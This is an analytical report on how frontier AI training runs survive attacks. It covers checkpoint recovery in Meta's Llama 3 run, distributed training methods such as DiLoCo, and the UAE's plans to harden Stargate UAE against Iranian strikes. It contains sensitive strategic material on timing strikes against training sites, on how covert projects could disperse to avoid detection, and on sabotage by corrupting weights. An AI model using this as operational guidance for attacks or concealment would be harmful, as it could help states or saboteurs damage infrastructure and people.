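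Reuters described the October strikes as apparently aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. That aim may partly explain why Ukraine chose Yandex, although Zelensky spoke only of retaliation. Yandex trains its models on the supercomputers, so the strikes may well have interrupted a training run, but its announcement covered only the condition of the machines. Yandex's services failed for a while and Russians noticed, which was enough for Ukraine's purposes.

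A state trying to stop a dangerous model would need to keep the training run from resuming. In early October, anyone could read in the press which Yandex data centers held the three supercomputers. By October 26, Yandex had moved them, saying only that the new locations were more secure. If Ukraine had wanted to keep them from finishing a training run, it would have had to find them again.

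## Checkpoints and recovery in the Llama 3 training run

After an attack, a developer that has recovered its machines or found others still has to resume training. Large developers do this often, because chips fail constantly even without an attack. Meta published an unusually detailed log of such failures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its paper on Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters (also called weights). Developers now recover much faster than they did then, but the log still shows clearly what a training run can withstand.

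### The failure log

Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. During a 54-day period, the training stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, mostly for maintenance or to change the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and their memory | 268 | 64% |
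| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

The paper puts the chips' share at 58.7%, but that total includes a misprinted percentage. The counts in the log add up to 64%.

All the chips work in step, so one bad chip can force the whole job to restart. Even so, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so each interruption took up less than 17 minutes on average, even if none of the lost time went to saving checkpoints. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the other failures. An attack that only crashed the job once a day would have added one interruption to the eight or nine that Meta already dealt with daily.

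The log is strong evidence that a run can survive hundreds of small failures, but it has no entry for a fire, a flood or the loss of a building. Whether a run could survive the loss of its whole cluster depends on its checkpoints.

### What a checkpoint contains

A model can run from its weights alone, but resuming its training smoothly requires more saved data. Meta used a version of Adam, a common method for deciding how far to adjust each weight. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent corrections and one of their squares, and developers usually also keep a more precise copy of the weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, also lists smaller items, such as the step number and the state of the random-number generators. Resuming also requires a record of which training data the run has already used.

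A weight typically takes two bytes. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, the Adam optimizer needs about six times as much memory as the weights, or another 12 bytes per parameter. At 14 bytes per parameter, the full state of Llama 3 405B is about 5.7 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Copying it over a 100-gigabit link takes seven to eight minutes. The weights alone are 810 gigabytes and take about a minute to copy.

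A project that lost everything except the weights could still continue. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes training on the Aurora supercomputer, where the developers saved a weights-only copy every 1,000 steps. Each copy took up an eighth of the space of a full checkpoint, and they could restart from it with Adam's averages reset. The averages then have to build up again, but the project keeps most of its progress. A copy that engineers made only to test the half-trained model elsewhere would therefore be enough to resume a run.

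### How often to save

A longer interval between checkpoints means less time spent saving but more work to redo after each failure. J. W. Young published a rule for choosing the best interval in 1974, and John Daly later refined it to include recovery time, according to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013).

Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let *F* be the average time between failures, *S* the time that training pauses for each save, *T* the interval between saves and *R* the time needed to restart. The time lost per failure is

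**(F/T) × S + T/2 + R**

The first term is the time spent on all the saves between two failures. The second is the work to be redone, because a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

**T = √(2 × S × F)**

For Llama 3, *F* was about 186 minutes. If each save paused training for one minute, the best interval between saves would be about 19 minutes. Saves and repeated work would then take up about 19 minutes per failure, or just over 10% of the time, not counting restarts. Meta lost less than that in total, so its saves probably paused training for much less than a minute. Saxena and colleagues say the pause typically lasts seconds, because most of the saving happens in the background. With a one-second pause, the best interval for Llama 3 would be two and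 a half minutes.

The examples in the first section assumed a day-old checkpoint, but on a run like Llama 3's the latest checkpoint would usually be only a few minutes old.

### Faster recovery since 2024

Larger clusters fail more often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips. If each save paused training for one minute, Young's rule would mean saving every six minutes and losing a third of the time to saves and repeated work. Restarting the whole cluster after a failure took up to 10 minutes, which alone left only 44% of the time for training.

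To solve this, Meta divided the chips into 10 to 20 groups, each holding a complete copy of the model's state. If a chip fails, only its group stops. The others keep training, and the stopped group copies the current state from one of them when it rejoins. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to three and raised the share of useful time to 80%. An ordinary job on about 32,000 chips, twice as many as Llama 3 used, had a useful share of 95% to 97%.

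Google began keeping spare copies of the model's state in memory with its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) reports that useful time on its largest job rose from 85% to 97%. In the run that *Gemini 2.5* describes, training continued with fewer chips after a local failure. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with at least 10 minutes under the older method. Hardware failed several times an hour, but the chips were computing for 93.4% of the run.

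ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, spent up to 97% of a three-month run on 9,600 chips training productively. Its system can save a checkpoint after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%, so there is little reason to save less often.

The newest methods can avoid going back to a checkpoint. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system that keeps the model's state in the chips' memory when the training program crashes, so that a standby program can take over. In tests on up to 72 chips, the system recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint-based methods. But if the chips need repair or replacement, the developer has to go back to an ordinary checkpoint.

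### What would survive an attack

Many of these improvements save time by keeping copies close to the chips, where an attack could destroy both. Chips and servers lose the contents of their memory when the power fails, so cutting power to a whole building could erase every copy held in memory there, unless batteries gave the machines time to write one to disk. Copies on disk survive a power cut, but fire or the water used to fight it may ruin the disks.

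| Where the copy is | Typical age | One machine fails | Building loses power | Building burns down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of chips and servers | Seconds | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Disks in the same building | Seconds to half an hour | Survives | Survives | Probably lost |
| Distant site | Half an hour to a day | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Published reliability estimates usually assume accidents. *FFTrainer* (2025) calculates that if machines fail at random, a run has a more than 99% chance of being able to recover from copies in memory over a 12-hour period, even with 10,000 machines. ByteDance designed its backups on the observation that several machines rarely fail together, and its tests treat the loss of 32 at once as a catastrophic case. A bomb or a large fire could destroy hundreds of neighboring machines together.

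ByteDance also stopped relying on remote storage for recovery because it was slow and sometimes failed. A project that did the same and made no other backups would have very recent checkpoints, all in one place. Meta still writes a full checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. "Remote" here means away from the training machines, though not necessarily in another city.

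Keeping a copy of the checkpoint at a distant site takes little bandwidth. If the Llama 3 team had sent a full checkpoint to another site every 19 minutes, it would have used about 40% of a 100-gigabit link. One copy a day would have used half a percent. Even a one-gigabit connection, which many homes have, could carry a full copy in under 13 hours. A covert project that feared someone would notice the traffic could have an employee carry a copy out on a hard drive.

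Some projects will neglect this, like the companies that kept their data only in Amazon's Bahrain region. But an attacker would be safer assuming that the project will lose at most a day's work.

### Corrupted checkpoints

A checkpoint is useful only if its contents are sound. If faulty chips or an intruder corrupt the weights, each new checkpoint will contain the damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises keeping the last three checkpoints and deleting older ones. At 19-minute intervals, the oldest of the three would be less than an hour old, so corruption that went unnoticed for an hour would be in all three.

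Finding the cause can take much longer than that. Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors. They traced these to seven machines after investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. In one case, the damage affected only 32 of the model's two trillion parameters.

Researchers disagree about whether slow error detection should change how often developers save. Saxena and colleagues find that the interval between saves should be slightly longer than the time it takes to notice an error. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) concludes that Young's rule remains a good approximation however late the error is detected. The second view seems right if the developer keeps enough old copies, because everything computed between the error and its detection is suspect and changing the interval cannot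 save that work.

Both papers give reason to keep older checkpoints, which take up little storage. Saving one full copy of Llama 3 405B per day for 100 days would take about 570 terabytes, or a quarter of one percent of Meta's 240-petabyte storage system. In the earlier example of sabotage that starts on day 50 and stays hidden until day 80, more than 2,200 checkpoints, saved every 19 minutes, would be suspect, but a copy from day 49 would still be good.

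The developer would also have to work out when the damage began. If its training is exactly repeatable, it can rerun a few steps from old checkpoints on trusted machines and compare the results with its records. By starting in the middle and halving the range each time, it could search 30 daily checkpoints in about five tests. Newer chips may catch accidental faults before they spread. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* describes hardware that repeats randomly chosen calculations whenever part of a chip is idle, with no loss of speed. This hardware has found faulty chips that every other test missed.

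### Resuming on fewer or different chips

A large checkpoint usually consists of thousands of pieces, because each chip saves its own share of the model. To resume on a smaller cluster, the software must divide the pieces up again. Developers do this routinely when they lose a few machines. *SPARe* (2026) treats the time to regroup the surviving chips as negligible, citing measurements of tens of milliseconds for hundreds of machines.

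Llama 3 also gives some idea of the effect of a larger loss, such as half the chips. Meta trained the model on 8,192 chips in one stage and 16,384 in others. With the smaller number, it gave each group of chips twice as much data per step, so the total per step stayed the same. Each chip also worked slightly faster, at 430 trillion operations per second instead of 400. Half the chips therefore ran at about 54% of the full cluster's speed, slightly better than the half speed in the first section's example.

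A lack of memory would rarely stop a project from resuming training. About 70 H100s could hold the full state of Llama 3 405B, although the training calculations need additional memory. A project reduced to a few hundred chips might be able to resume, but would need years to finish.

Redistributing a checkpoint among chips can go wrong, and ByteDance lists such mistakes among the causes of jobs that hang without an error message. When Meta compared different ways of dividing Llama 3 among chips, it found and fixed several numerical problems that affected training.

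Switching to another make of chip would be harder. The checkpoint is a set of numbers that any suitable chip can read, but much of the software that makes training fast is written for one manufacturer's hardware. A team that had prepared a second version of that software in advance could switch fairly quickly, while one that started after the attack might need weeks or months.

### The value of an unfinished model

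So far, "delay" has meant the time until the project has the model it originally planned. But a project that loses its cluster late in the run could decide that the model it already has is good enough.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one in 2022, and Meta's team followed their general approach when planning Llama 3. It predicts the training loss as

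**loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28**

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Llama 3's compute budget implies about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.819. If the run had stopped at 70% of its compute, the model would have seen 10.9 trillion tokens, and the predicted loss is 1.828, about half a percent higher. Stopping halfway would raise the loss by about 1%, and stopping after a fifth of the run by 2.6%.

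The half-percent difference looks small because most of the loss is the fixed 1.69, which no amount of training can remove. The gap is easier to interpret in terms of compute. A model stopped at 70% of its training should be roughly as good as one from a project that started with 30% less compute. If the compute behind leading models quadruples each year, the stopped model is three or four months behind the finished version.

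This estimate is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to much smaller models, and Meta's team warns that scaling laws derived from small runs can be unreliable. Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. In Meta's forecasts, scores on a reasoning test follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so a small improvement in loss can change the score a lot on the steep part of the curve. The last 30% of a run could therefore matter a great deal if a dangerous ability emerged during it.

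The formula also assumes that the developer gradually lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, by the end of each run. At the 70% point of Meta's schedule, the learning rate would still have been about a fifth of its peak, compared with 1% at the end. The weights would still have been changing too much at each step, so the model would have performed worse than the formula predicts. A developer can recover much of the difference by quickly lowering the learning rate in a short finishing phase. Meta ended its run by lowering the rate to zero, using more high-quality data and averaging several checkpoints.

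An interrupted model might also need later stages of training. Meta taught Llama 3 to handle long documents only near the end, using about 800 billion tokens, or 5% of the total. It then trained the model further to follow instructions. These later stages have become more important since 2024. For Gemini 2.5, for example, Google increased the compute it used for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A model that had missed this stage could be much weaker than the scaling law suggests. However, reinforcement learning may be less vulnerable to attack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a setup in which the machines that generate and score answers hold no training progress, and a failed one can restart in under a minute, so only the machines that update the weights need checkpoints.

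Suppose an attack destroys the cluster on day 70 of a 100-day run, but a day-old checkpoint survives, and 30 days later the project finds another cluster that is half as fast. The remaining 31 days of training would take 62 days there, so the planned model would be ready on day 162, about two months late. If the project instead settled for a finishing phase worth 5% of the original run, that would take 10 days on the new cluster and produce a somewhat weaker model on day 110, 10 days late.

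## Training runs spread over several sites

A project that loses its only cluster must find another before it can resume training. A project could avoid this wait by training one model on several clusters from the start, far enough apart that a single strike cannot reach them all. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this distributed training when a central body coordinates the sites, as a government would in a covert project. Many of the public experiments have instead pooled chips from independent contributors, and their training runs were much smaller than those of the leading AI companies.

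### Why chips usually sit together

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and uses part of the current batch of data to calculate how each weight should change. The groups average these proposed changes, called gradients, and apply the same update to every copy. No group can start the next batch until the averaging is finished, so one slow connection slows the whole run.

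A gradient contains a number for every weight, so each exchange is very large. High-speed cables inside a data center are fast enough to carry it, but the public internet is too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 updates to train. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

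A developer that wants to use distant sites can therefore build much faster connections between them, or have them exchange updates less often.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known way to exchange updates less often comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, call it distributed low-communication training. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
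2. Each site trains alone for *H* steps, usually dozens or hundreds.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference records everything that changed in those steps.
4. The sites pool these differences and average them.
5. A second procedure uses the average to update the shared weights. It also has momentum, which means that it moves further in directions that earlier rounds favored.
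6. Every site copies the updated weights and begins the next round.

If *θ* is the shared set of weights at the start of a round, and *θ*₁ to *θ*ₖ are the weights that the *k* sites end up with, the average difference is

**Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]/k**

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. Subtracting 0.07 from 1.00 gives 0.93, halfway between the two sites' values. If earlier rounds had also lowered this weight, momentum would lower it a little more.

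Each exchange is about as large as one in ordinary training, but the sites exchange data only once every *H* steps, so total communication falls by a factor of *H*. However, the sites' models drift apart while they train alone, and averaging several good models does not always produce a good one.

In the original experiment, this drift did little harm. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight groups of chips, which exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better text prediction). Ordinary training with the same data and compute reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3 405B.

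### Runs over the internet

A year later, the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes a 42-day run on up to 112 H100 chips in as many as eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia. Each group of eight chips trained for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, between exchanges with the other groups. When all the machines were in the United States, an exchange typically took 103 seconds, and the chips spent 96% of the time computing. With machines on three continents, an exchange typically took almost eight minutes, and the share of time spent computing fell to 83%.

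The company's next model, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), had 32 billion parameters and learned through reinforcement learning on a global network of contributors. Reinforcement learning suits distant machines because most of them only generate answers and can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. However, Prime Intellect started from an existing model, so the run did not include pretraining, the hardest stage to spread across sites. The company later trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place.

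Two runs from 2026 went further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model, which appears to be the largest anyone has finished training over the internet. Anyone could provide chips, and an average of 16.9 participants contributed to each update. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates.

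The other model, Orion-100B, is larger, but its developers have described only an early part of its training. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that training ran at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralized run announced, but says it used only 48 chips. At the efficiency Cruz reports, those chips would need more than eight years to train a model this size on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb.

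| Run | Parameters | Machines | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s in up to eight data centers | Computing 83–96% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 17 participants, most with eight B200s | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B (early training only) | 100 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centers | About 65% of data-center speed |

None of these runs was close to frontier scale. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch knew of in 2025. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says such a model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but seems a bit old-fashioned now.

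The compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that, at those rates, internet runs would need another five and a half years to catch up. It doubts they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers are unlikely to assemble enough chips. A government that already owns the chips would not have that problem, so the small size of these runs is weak evidence of what a state could do.

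### Fast links between large data centers

The big AI companies have mostly chosen faster connections. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra, one of the leading models of its time, in several data centers, according to the research company SemiAnalysis. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. For Gemini 2.5, Google used several buildings near one another. Frontier training has therefore spread beyond a single building, but perhaps not over distances that would make an attack much harder.

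Longer distances also seem workable. In a 2025 test, NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at over 96% of the efficiency of a single site. At that rate, a run that takes 100 days at one site would take about four days longer.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates how large a training run spread over several sites could be. Its example is a hypothetical network of 23 data centers near gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber-optic cable. The network would draw 10 gigawatts and contain about 3.7 million chips. In 100 days it could carry out 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 100 times as many as Grok 4's training took.

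This plan does not use DiLoCo, so the sites would have to exchange gradients at every step. The run has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Each exchange must take less than a quarter of a second, or the run will lengthen by more than 5%. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the cable, and transmitting the gradients takes most of the remaining time, even at 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would still cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centers, excluding chips.

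Nobody could hide a project of that size. But the estimate suggests that distance alone would not stop a state from linking a few smaller sites if it had the cables or could lay them.

Companies still prefer to build in one place when they can. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But Shilov (2026) writes in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to link them across regions. Power shortages may therefore lead companies to spread out their training even if they don't expect an attack.

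### Losing some of the sites

Suppose a project trains on five equal sites, and each holds the full state of the run. If an attack destroys some of them and the others continue at once, the project does not have to wait for new machines and loses almost no work. In the first section's formula for delay, *a* and *L* are then close to zero. If *m* of *n* sites are lost with *R* days of training left, the formula reduces to

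**delay = R × m/(n − m)**

| Sites destroyed, out of five | Speed left | Delay with 20 days to go | Delay with 60 days to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 5 days | 15 days |
| Two | 60% | 13 days | 40 days |
| Three | 40% | 30 days | 90 days |
| Four | 20% | 80 days | 240 days |

Later strikes delay the run much more than the first ones do. With 20 days of training left, striking the fourth site adds 50 days to the delay, ten times as much as striking the first. An attacker that could reach only one or two sites might decide that a delay of five to 13 days was not worth the consequences.

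These figures assume that the project never replaces what it lost. In the first section's example, a strike on a project's only cluster with 20 days of training left caused a 52-day delay because the project waited 30 days for a cluster half as fast. If the same replacement arrived after a strike on four of the five sites, the delay would be only 30 days. The surviving site would do six days' worth of the original training during the wait, and the project would then finish the remaining 14 days' worth in 20 days at 70% of the original speed.

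Each surviving site holds an up-to-date copy of the run. To force the project to start over, an attacker would have to destroy all five sites and every checkpoint stored elsewhere.

Breaking the connections between sites would do less damage. If all five sites lost contact for ten days, the project could at worst keep one site's work and discard the rest. It would then have made two days of progress in ten and would finish eight days late. Sites using DiLoCo might lose less time by merging their updates once the connections returned, though nobody has shown that this works well after such a long separation.

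### Whether the other sites would keep going

The calculation depends on the surviving sites continuing to train without interruption. In the original DiLoCo, the sites had to wait for one another at each exchange, so one disabled site could stall the others until the software removed it from the run.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this weakness. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, waits briefly for stragglers and then continues without the rest. Groups that have processed more data count for more in the average. A group that returns after a long absence copies another's state, as in Meta's system.

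Researchers trained models on real chips while simulating the failures of a far larger cluster. With 1.2 million simulated chips, each failing about once a year, ordinary training made useful progress 58% of the time, even when it could continue on fewer chips. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88%, and the resulting model scored about the same on tests. The largest model in the experiments had 9 billion parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the same method has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over ordinary internet links, with results that matched those from a single data center.

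These simulated failures were random and mostly temporary, whereas an attack would remove whole sites together, perhaps permanently. The closest real example comes from INTELLECT-1, which lost four of its 12 groups of chips at once. Jaghouar and colleagues found that such a loss could make training unstable, and chose to resume from a checkpoint. Resuming from a checkpoint delays a project much less than replacing a cluster would, but each group had only eight chips, so the result may not apply to large sites.

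The calculation also applies only if each site holds the whole model. Orion-100B's developers divided the model into 16 consecutive parts and put them on different machines so that each chip needed less memory. If every copy of one part were in the same building, losing that building would stop the run until the project loaded that part from a checkpoint onto other machines. Splitting a model this way can make a run easier to interrupt than keeping the model in one place, because there are more buildings whose loss would halt it.

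Using several sites also gives a saboteur more places to enter. If an intruder corrupts the weights at one site, the damage can reach all the others at the next exchange. Covenant-72B's organizers faced a similar problem because strangers were supplying the updates. Their software tested whether contributions reduced the model's error on samples of data, and scaled them so that no single participant could dominate the average. A government project could use the same checks on its own sites. They would probably catch crude interference, but subtle changes that did no visible harm on the samples might still get through.

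### What dispersal costs the project

A project with more sites needs more buildings, power connections, cooling equipment and staff. It also needs separate permits for each location and has more equipment that can fail, which are among the reasons Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses. Each addition gives a rival another chance to notice the project. Rahman points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that using more hardware to finish sooner means more sites, higher costs and greater visibility.

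Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of finding any particular site before the run ends, and each search succeeds or fails independently. With five sites, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one but less than a 1% chance of finding four or more. Dispersal would then make the rival much more likely to learn of the run and much less likely to be able to stop it.

In practice, the searches would not be independent. The sites belong to one project and probably share suppliers, managers and software, and they have to communicate. An informant who knew of one might know of them all. But smaller sites are harder to pick out in satellite images, so a rival may be less likely to discover the project through any one of them. Which effect is stronger would depend on how the rival gathers intelligence. An analyst studying photographs would have far more trouble finding five sites than a spy inside the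 project, who might find them almost as easily as one.

The attacker would also have to decide when to act. Striking the first site it found would delay the run by a few days and alert the project to protect the others, but if the attacker waited until it had found four sites, the run might finish first.

Dispersal can also slow the run, which gives the rival more time. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one DiLoCo site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute, so matching the original model would take 1.5 times as much. If each doubling of the number of sites raises the compute needed by the same proportion, five sites would need about 1.37 times as much, and a 100-day run would take 137 days. Dispersal would reduce the damage from an attack, but the project would lose those 37 days even if no attack came.

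This estimate of the penalty may be too high for a large project. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found little or no loss of quality with eight groups, and reports that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. Dedicated cables between sites could avoid most of the penalty, as NVIDIA's test suggests, but building them could attract attention, so a covert project would have to choose between a greater risk of being noticed and training that may take longer.

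Distributed training is one reason Wildeford and Delaney doubt that targeted strikes could disrupt AI development. A commenter on their essay replies that states might agree to keep their compute centralized, because each would prefer to remain able to stop the other's projects. Such an agreement would limit declared data centers more easily than hidden ones. It could still help against a covert run if inspectors treated an undeclared link between two data centers as a breach, because they would not have to prove what the computers were doing.

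## Hardened data centers and the redesign of Stargate UAE

Spreading a training run over several sites limits how much one strike can destroy. A developer can also harden each site, for example with burial, concrete, air defense or isolation from outside networks. In 2026, the United Arab Emirates began considering hardening for one of the world's largest AI projects after Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the country.

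### A five-gigawatt target

The presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Its planned capacity of 5 gigawatts would make it the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is to cost $30 billion. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. In return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States.

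Iran began threatening such projects soon after the war started. In March 2026, its Revolutionary Guard declared that sites in the Middle East linked to 18 American technology companies were legitimate targets. The companies included Oracle, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the supposed location with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

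The map may well have been right. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops and had already been attacked during the war. The site's location had not been public, but nobody could hide a 26-square-kilometer campus for long.

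### What the review would change

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first Iranian attacks, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Four of them said the UAE would now probably build a network of data centers around the country instead of a single campus. The first phase would go ahead as planned, with some changes to protect it from air attacks, and the rest would be spread over several sites.

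Officials were also considering putting some of the data centers underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those with military data, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert but has mountains in the north and northeast. The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and will probably also include blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems. Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that parts of Dubai's new airport may also go underground.

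Reuters could not find out how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

By early December, nobody had announced a decision on the redesign, but construction had continued. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data center company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, was starting to bring them into service, and was preparing to build the next phase. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) adds that Khazna would soon deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate, which may be unrelated to the redesign.

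If the UAE divided the remaining 4 gigawatts among eight sites, each would have 500 megawatts, 50 times the size at which satellites can usually pick out a data center. Dispersal would limit the damage from any one strike, but Iran could still find the sites easily.

### What each kind of protection does

Burying a data center deep enough under rock or earth can protect its chips from even the heaviest conventional bombs, which is why Iran has moved centrifuges into a mountain. Reinforced walls and roofs are quicker to build. They can protect against small drones, flying debris or the blast from a near miss, but a direct hit by a heavy bomb would probably still destroy the chips inside.

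Air defense is less likely to stop every weapon as the number of weapons grows. If 20 drones head for one data center and the defenders have a 95% chance of shooting down each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. Even at 99%, it is 18%. Air defense therefore works best together with a building that can survive a few hits. It also becomes more expensive if the developer spreads its computers out, because eight sites need more interceptors than one.

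When the main supply fails, spare power and cooling keep the chips running or at least let them shut down safely. These spare systems may not help in a fire, because firefighters may shut off the backup generators too, as they did at Amazon's site in the UAE.

These measures can greatly shorten the delay even if they don't keep the run going. In the first section's example, losing the cluster delayed a run with a day-old checkpoint by 52 days. If the chips had been well protected and the strike had only cut off their power for ten days, the delay would have been 11 days. An attacker would then have to strike repeatedly to cause the delay that one strike on an ordinary building could cause.

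None of this protects against sabotage. Isolating a cluster from outside networks blocks remote hackers, but Stuxnet reached an isolated plant because an agent carried it in. An isolated cluster therefore also needs background checks on employees and contractors. These checks also make it less likely that an informant will reveal a covert run. However, they slow hiring and exclude some people the project may need, and a patient intelligence service may still recruit someone who has passed.

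Isolation also conflicts with dispersal. A project that trains one model at five sites has to connect them, and each connection gives attackers another possible way in.

### Whether a frontier cluster can go underground

MAIM describes burial as impractical for the largest clusters. It estimates that a data center takes three to five times as long to build underground as on the surface. Building underground also costs more and leaves less room to expand. Cooling is a particular problem because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. The operator of a 1-gigawatt cluster would have to move about a gigawatt of heat out of the rock for as long as the cluster ran.

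The extra construction time is a serious obstacle for a developer in a race. Khazna finished the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi about 19 months after the groundbreaking. At three to five times that long, the same 200 megawatts underground would have taken roughly five to eight years. Even the faster underground project would have needed 38 more months, and if the power of the largest data center kept doubling every ten months, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. Growth may well slow before then, but a developer that buried its main cluster would still fall far behind.

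Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. In Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt network, the data centers cost about $9 billion per gigawatt without their chips. If Stargate UAE's costs are similar, tripling this cost would raise the project's total from $30 billion to $48 billion. A government that expected an attack might pay the extra $18 billion to protect $21 billion worth of chips and other equipment.

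Developers in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centers in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. One of the larger ones, Lefdal, is in a former mine on the Norwegian coast and is cooled with water from a fjord. Its operator has advertised room for about 200 megawatts. The table compares Lefdal with the Emirati project and with the range of sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to hide. The last column shows how long each would take to repeat the training of Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025. The clusters are assumed to use H100 chips, which draw about a kilowatt each with cooling, and to run them as fast as Meta did when training Llama 3.

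| Site | Power | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cluster, low end of the range | 10 MW | 4 years |
| Hidden cluster, high end of the range | 100 MW | 145 days |
| Lefdal mine, at its advertised limit | 200 MW | 72 days |
| First two buildings of the UAE campus | 200 MW | 72 days |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1,000 MW | 14 days |
| Whole UAE campus | 5,000 MW | 3 days |

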